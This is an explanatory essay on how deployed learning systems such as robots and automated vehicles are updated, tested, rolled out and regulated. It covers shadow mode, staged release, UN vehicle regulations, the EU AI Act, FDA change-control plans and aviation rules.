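The main danger for a car that stops on a motorway is being hit from behind. A driver approaching at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 145 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 metres away, and there is no room to swerve, they will hit it at about 47 mph. Stopping is also dangerous on a railway crossing, in rising water or in the path of an ambulance, and an aircraft can't stop in flight at all.

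Hoel and colleagues trained a truck agent that falls back on hard braking when it is too uncertain about every available action. Hard braking would be a poor response to a false alarm in fast traffic. They say a real vehicle would probably also need a separate safety layer.

Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi in San Francisco that misjudged its situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. The manoeuvre caused harm because the car chose it based on the same mistaken perception.

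A fast vehicle needs a backup that can keep driving long enough to reach a safe place, and a check that nobody is in the way before it moves. The agent also learns little from stopping, because someone still has to demonstrate how to get around an obstacle such as a flooded road.

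## Limits on when and how a deployed system may change

After a person has shown a robot the way around a flooded road, the company that runs the robot must decide when the robot may act on the lesson. The most cautious policy is to allow no learning while the robot is in service. The robot works with fixed parameters and records what happens. Engineers then retrain a copy and deploy it only after a series of checks. Most rules for dangerous machines assume something like this procedure, but they differ on who must approve a change and how far in advance.

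### From recording to release

Suppose delivery robots keep slipping on wet metal gratings. The robots send the company recordings of their slips, along with a sample of uneventful trips, because a policy trained only on slips might learn to move very slowly everywhere. People label the recordings, and engineers retrain the policy on a mixture of new and old data.

The candidate then goes through the update gate, which should test it on situations kept out of the training data and on every past failure the company knows about. Engineers should set the pass marks before they see the results, since a team under pressure may otherwise lower a mark that the candidate just missed. They should also compare the candidate with older versions, because small losses can add up over several updates even when each one passes.

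According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency praised a paper on AI in vehicles for highlighting this sequence of development, testing, freezing and deployment. Wang and colleagues' robot fleet, by contrast, had no such testing and freezing step between training and work. Delaying updates may reduce final performance only slightly, as Gu and colleagues' robot did about as well when it trained only after its session. But the delay prolongs the fault that the update is meant to fix.

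### Running the new version silently

Before the new version controls anything, the company can run it in shadow mode on working robots. The old and new versions receive the same sensor data, but only the old one controls the robot, while the computer records what the new one would have done. This exposes nobody to the new version's mistakes. It also tests the software with real weather, dirty cameras and the robot's own computer, so it can reveal crashes and slow responses that a laboratory test missed.

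For software that only labels things, running a new version silently alongside the old one can come close to a full test. If both versions read the same X-rays, doctors can compare their answers with the eventual diagnosis, and neither version changes the images. An agent's actions, however, affect what it sees next, so a silent run tests it less fully.

Suppose the new version steers 2 centimetres closer to the kerb each second than the old one. The log shows only a 2-centimetre difference each time, because the old version is driving and every comparison starts from its usual line. If the new version were in control and didn't correct itself, the robot would be 40 centimetres closer after 20 seconds, and possibly in the road. The log also can't show how pedestrians would react to a robot that brakes later, because the pedestrians in it are reacting to the old version.

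Engineers can replay the disagreements in a simulator, though the replays are only as accurate as the simulator. If the versions make ten decisions a second and disagree on one in 1,000, they disagree 36 times an hour. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would produce almost 6 million disagreements a week at an average of 25 mph, so a program has to choose which ones people look at.

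Agreement between the current and new versions is weak evidence of safety, because the log shows nothing unusual if both would drive into a closed freeway lane. If only the new version would have turned away at the closure sign, the log contains one useful disagreement, followed by several minutes of the new version's responses to a work zone it would never have entered.

A silent version of a learning agent also can't learn from the results of its own proposals unless a model can simulate those results, as in Phan and colleagues' rover.

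### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

A company can find out what a new version's actions lead to only by letting it control vehicles, so a careful company releases it to a few vehicles first. Suppose an update adds a fault that causes one injury crash every 100,000 miles. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, releasing the update to every car at once would cause about 40 such crashes in the first week. Releasing it to 1 per cent of the fleet would cause 0.4 on average, but the company would have only a 33 per cent chance of seeing even one that week. Two weeks at 5 per cent would raise the chance to 98 per cent, but would cause about four crashes. A very small first stage therefore protects people only if the company runs it long enough or watches for something more common than injuries.

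The European Commission presented one test of such indicators to a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, researchers used driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would help much when a car drives into floodwater on an empty road.

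The first vehicles to run a new version also need to encounter the conditions that the rest will face. A month of driving in a dry city provides little evidence of how the version handles rain. Even a representative sample can miss problems that depend on how many vehicles run the new version. If 1 per cent of Waymo's cars had tried a more hesitant version during the San Francisco blackout, they would hardly have affected traffic, and staff could have answered their requests quickly.

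The company should decide in advance which results will make it stop the release, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Restoring that version brings back its faults, including any security hole the update had closed. The old version may not work with maps or stored notes that the company has changed since the update, and supervisors who have adjusted to the new version's weak points will have to adjust again.

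### What the UN rules require when a car changes

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 sets harmonised requirements that other countries can also adopt, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

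UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that makers need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. They must show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must monitor and report on its performance after deployment. The proposed global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and road testing with a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

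An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, governs software updates. The maker must have a certified process for managing them, which includes identifying the software on each vehicle and assessing whether an update affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the maker must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update. A car must also be able to restore its earlier software or reach a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This protects against a failed installation, but the maker has to rely on monitoring to catch an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive badly.

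Even without a ban, learning on the road is impractical because the maker would have to assess whether each new version of the software affected the approval. A car that changed its parameters once a minute would go through 1,440 versions a day. If all 3,791 cars in Waymo's April 2026 recall learned separately at that rate, they would produce about 5.5 million a day.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a paper that reached the UN forum in late 2026 states that regulated automotive safety systems do not train incrementally in the field, and that retraining creates a new version that must be validated and assessed again. The summary names no author, and the paper describes current practice rather than a legal prohibition, but older records support much of it. In 2022 an expert from OICA, the international association of carmakers, backed the working party's view that a new version of AI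 software needs approval if it is relevant to a vehicle's type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

The forum's own June 2024 guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024), uses a looser test. Under it, updates to AI functions should not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes, and "significantly" leaves room for argument. The drafters changed the title from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough.

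Regulators evidently consider the question unsettled. Their work list for the next phase of the driving rules includes "software parameter adaptation", thresholds for system updates, and systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task. The responsible group's proposals are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

All these rules are hard to apply to systems that adapt through memory. When Waymo sends its cars information about a power cut, they behave differently at dark junctions although their parameters stay the same. Requiring approval for each message would be unreasonable. But a car could also record a false note of its own that a level crossing is always clear, and that change might not trigger a rule based on software versions.

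In the United States, companies do not need federal approval before releasing a new version. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft global regulation to help the government form a position. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, and one proposed chapter would cover safety monitoring and improvements after deployment.

### Approving the maker's process

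In October 2026 the Netherlands gave the UN group on AI in vehicles a different proposal, under which makers would run an "AI Management System" covering their data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements, and AI products would not need special test procedures or re-approval when their models are updated. The forum has not adopted the proposal.

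Approving each version separately is slow and may reveal little, which is the case for assessing the maker's update process instead. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems_Homologations Perspective* argues that traditional, static approval is becoming inadequate for vehicles that learn and adapt. An authority that retests a model for a week can't detect a small change in the rate of fatal crashes. It might learn more by checking whether the maker's release process compares updates with all earlier versions, keeps its test data separate and can stop a release. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, write that the safety assurance needed for AI in such critical systems is still not in place. Authorities that approve each version therefore have no settled method to apply.

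The Dutch proposal has the same problem, since auditors would have no settled method either. A company can also follow a careful process and still release a version that doesn't work, as Waymo's school-bus update suggests.

Processes can deteriorate too. The UN group's draft document on AI lists "process drift" among the risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Britain had earlier suggested adding poor change management (GlobalAutoRegs). If a maker's certificate replaces approval of each update, a decline in its process could affect many versions before the next audit. The proposal would be stronger if authorities could still review a particular update, such as one that changes how a car responds to school buses. The group plans to submit a formal version of its document in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs), but the document describes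 risks and practices without setting binding requirements.

### Changes agreed in advance

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical means that keep the system in compliance.

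How much the exemption covers depends on how specific the description has to be. If a maker could write only that its robot will "improve with experience", nearly any change would be exempt. But the maker can't list in advance everything the robot will learn, because learning is most useful in situations that nobody foresaw. A workable plan would probably limit the results of learning. For example, the maker could let a delivery robot learn its routes and when to start braking, while a fixed filter holds it to walking pace and keeps it at least half a metre from people. An update that removed the filter would fall outside the plan.

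Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a robot may underrate an alley, avoid it, and so never correct the estimate. The maker would have to look for such effects, but the article doesn't specify an update gate. Recital 155 adds that monitoring after sale is key to dealing promptly with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties, but the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to do this monitoring.

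These articles don't apply directly to cars. As the vehicle-inspection company DEKRA (2025) explains, the Act regulates their driver-assistance systems indirectly, through vehicle type approval. For AI in products that the Act covers directly, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2027 under the 2024 text, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, the requirements for those products do not yet apply in December 2026.

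American medical-device law has included a similar idea for longer. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can be automatic or require human action, and they can be the same for every device or vary by hospital or patient.

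Suppose a program detects eye disease in photographs. Its plan might let the maker retrain it for a second brand of camera, provided it still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fresh set of images. If the retrained version finds only 88 per cent, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker needs a new application to have the program detect a different disease as well.

The American plan is the more concrete model because it ties permission to a test protocol that the regulator has reviewed. It would be harder to apply to a car. Engineers can test the old and new versions of the eye program on the same photographs, but recorded drives can't test a car as completely. A plan for a car would also have to specify simulation, supervised driving and staged release. Even for medical software, the approval simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that a plan should prevent gradual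 decline over many permitted updates.

### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the maker's risk assessment to set the limits of the safety functions and to cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

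Under such limits, a factory robot could learn a faster way to stack boxes inside its fenced area, but not to work faster by shortening the delay before it stops for a person. This resembles putting a safety filter around a learning policy, and somebody still has to identify the dangerous changes in advance.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Whether this includes frozen systems, which no longer learn, is in dispute. For example, a robot arm might recognise a hand in its path using a neural network whose parameters engineers fixed before sale. Under the narrow reading, the arm is exempt from this requirement because its behaviour no longer evolves, but under the broad reading it is covered because its behaviour came out of machine learning.

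The wording favours the narrow reading, because "evolving" ordinarily describes something that is still changing, and the legislators replaced the term "AI systems" used in the Commission's original proposal. But the broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the recitals justify stricter treatment partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and a frozen network is still opaque and dependent on data. For example, if its training data included no gloved hands, it may fail to stop the arm when a gloved hand is in the way. Makers of frozen systems need an answer soon, because some of them may be able to avoid an outside assessment on the narrow reading.

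### Aviation's exclusion of learning in flight

Aviation regulators are the most cautious. EASA's guidance covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. A manufacturer can train a new version on the ground with data from earlier flights, but must then show that it meets the requirements.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their assurance as separate problems. Evidence gathered before approval can support learned AI for as long as the aircraft flies in the expected conditions. Learning AI would need new evidence throughout its service life.

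These positions don't rule out every controller that adjusts itself. The MH-96 on the X-15 changed its gains in flight by a fixed procedure, decades before aircraft used machine learning, and engineers can sometimes prove limits on what such a procedure will do. They have no comparable general method for a large network that changes its own parameters. An aircraft also can't stop in mid-air while someone investigates a bad update, so a delay in accepting the technology is easier to justify for aircraft than for pavement robots.

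### Known faults and untested corrections

The main objection to freezing a deployed system is that it leaves known faults in service. A robot that could learn today not to drive across wet gratings may go on slipping for weeks while engineers retrain and test its replacement, and a requirement for renewed approval can add to the wait. But a correction can also introduce a new fault. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada has proposed that the UN group list "regression or catastrophic forgetting" among the risks of AI in vehicles. The proposal is evidence that the hazard is recognised, but not of how often it occurs.

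The two sides disagree about quantities that a company can at least estimate. Let h be the number of collisions the known fault causes each week, and w the number of weeks that testing takes. Let q be the chance that an untested correction adds a new fault, g the number of collisions the new fault causes each week, and t the number of weeks before the company finds and removes it. If the correction works and all the collisions are equally bad, releasing it at once is better only if

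h × w > q × g × t

Suppose the known fault causes two collisions a week and testing takes four weeks, so waiting would mean eight collisions. If releasing at once has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a new fault that causes ten collisions a week, it adds an expected one collision for every week the new fault goes unnoticed. Immediate release is better only if the company would find and remove the new fault within eight weeks.

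Waymo's record gives little reason to assume that removing re-approval requirements would speed up fixes. The company still had no permanent fix for freeway construction zones after about seven months, and re-approval can't explain the delay because no federal authority had to approve its updates. The difficulty was producing a fix that worked, and dropping the tests would have made it harder to tell whether one did.

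The calculation also changes if the company restricts the system during the wait. If the robots avoid streets with gratings in wet weather and this prevents nine-tenths of the collisions, the expected number of collisions over a four-week wait falls from eight to 0.8. Such a restriction needs much less testing than a retrained policy, because the robots behave as before wherever they are still allowed to go. A restriction works only for a fault that somebody has recognised and can describe, which is a reason to prefer a known fault to an unknown one that does the same harm.

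Some known faults can't be avoided by restricting where the vehicles operate, such as a security hole that attackers may already be using or brakes that respond late on every road. The operator can then take the whole fleet out of service, which is safe for parked delivery robots but could strand people who depend on the vehicles. Alternatively, it can send out a narrow correction, such as a fixed rule in the safety filter that makes the car brake earlier, and leave the learned policy unchanged. Engineers can test such a rule much faster than a new network, though they still need to check that earlier braking doesn't cause rear-end collisions.
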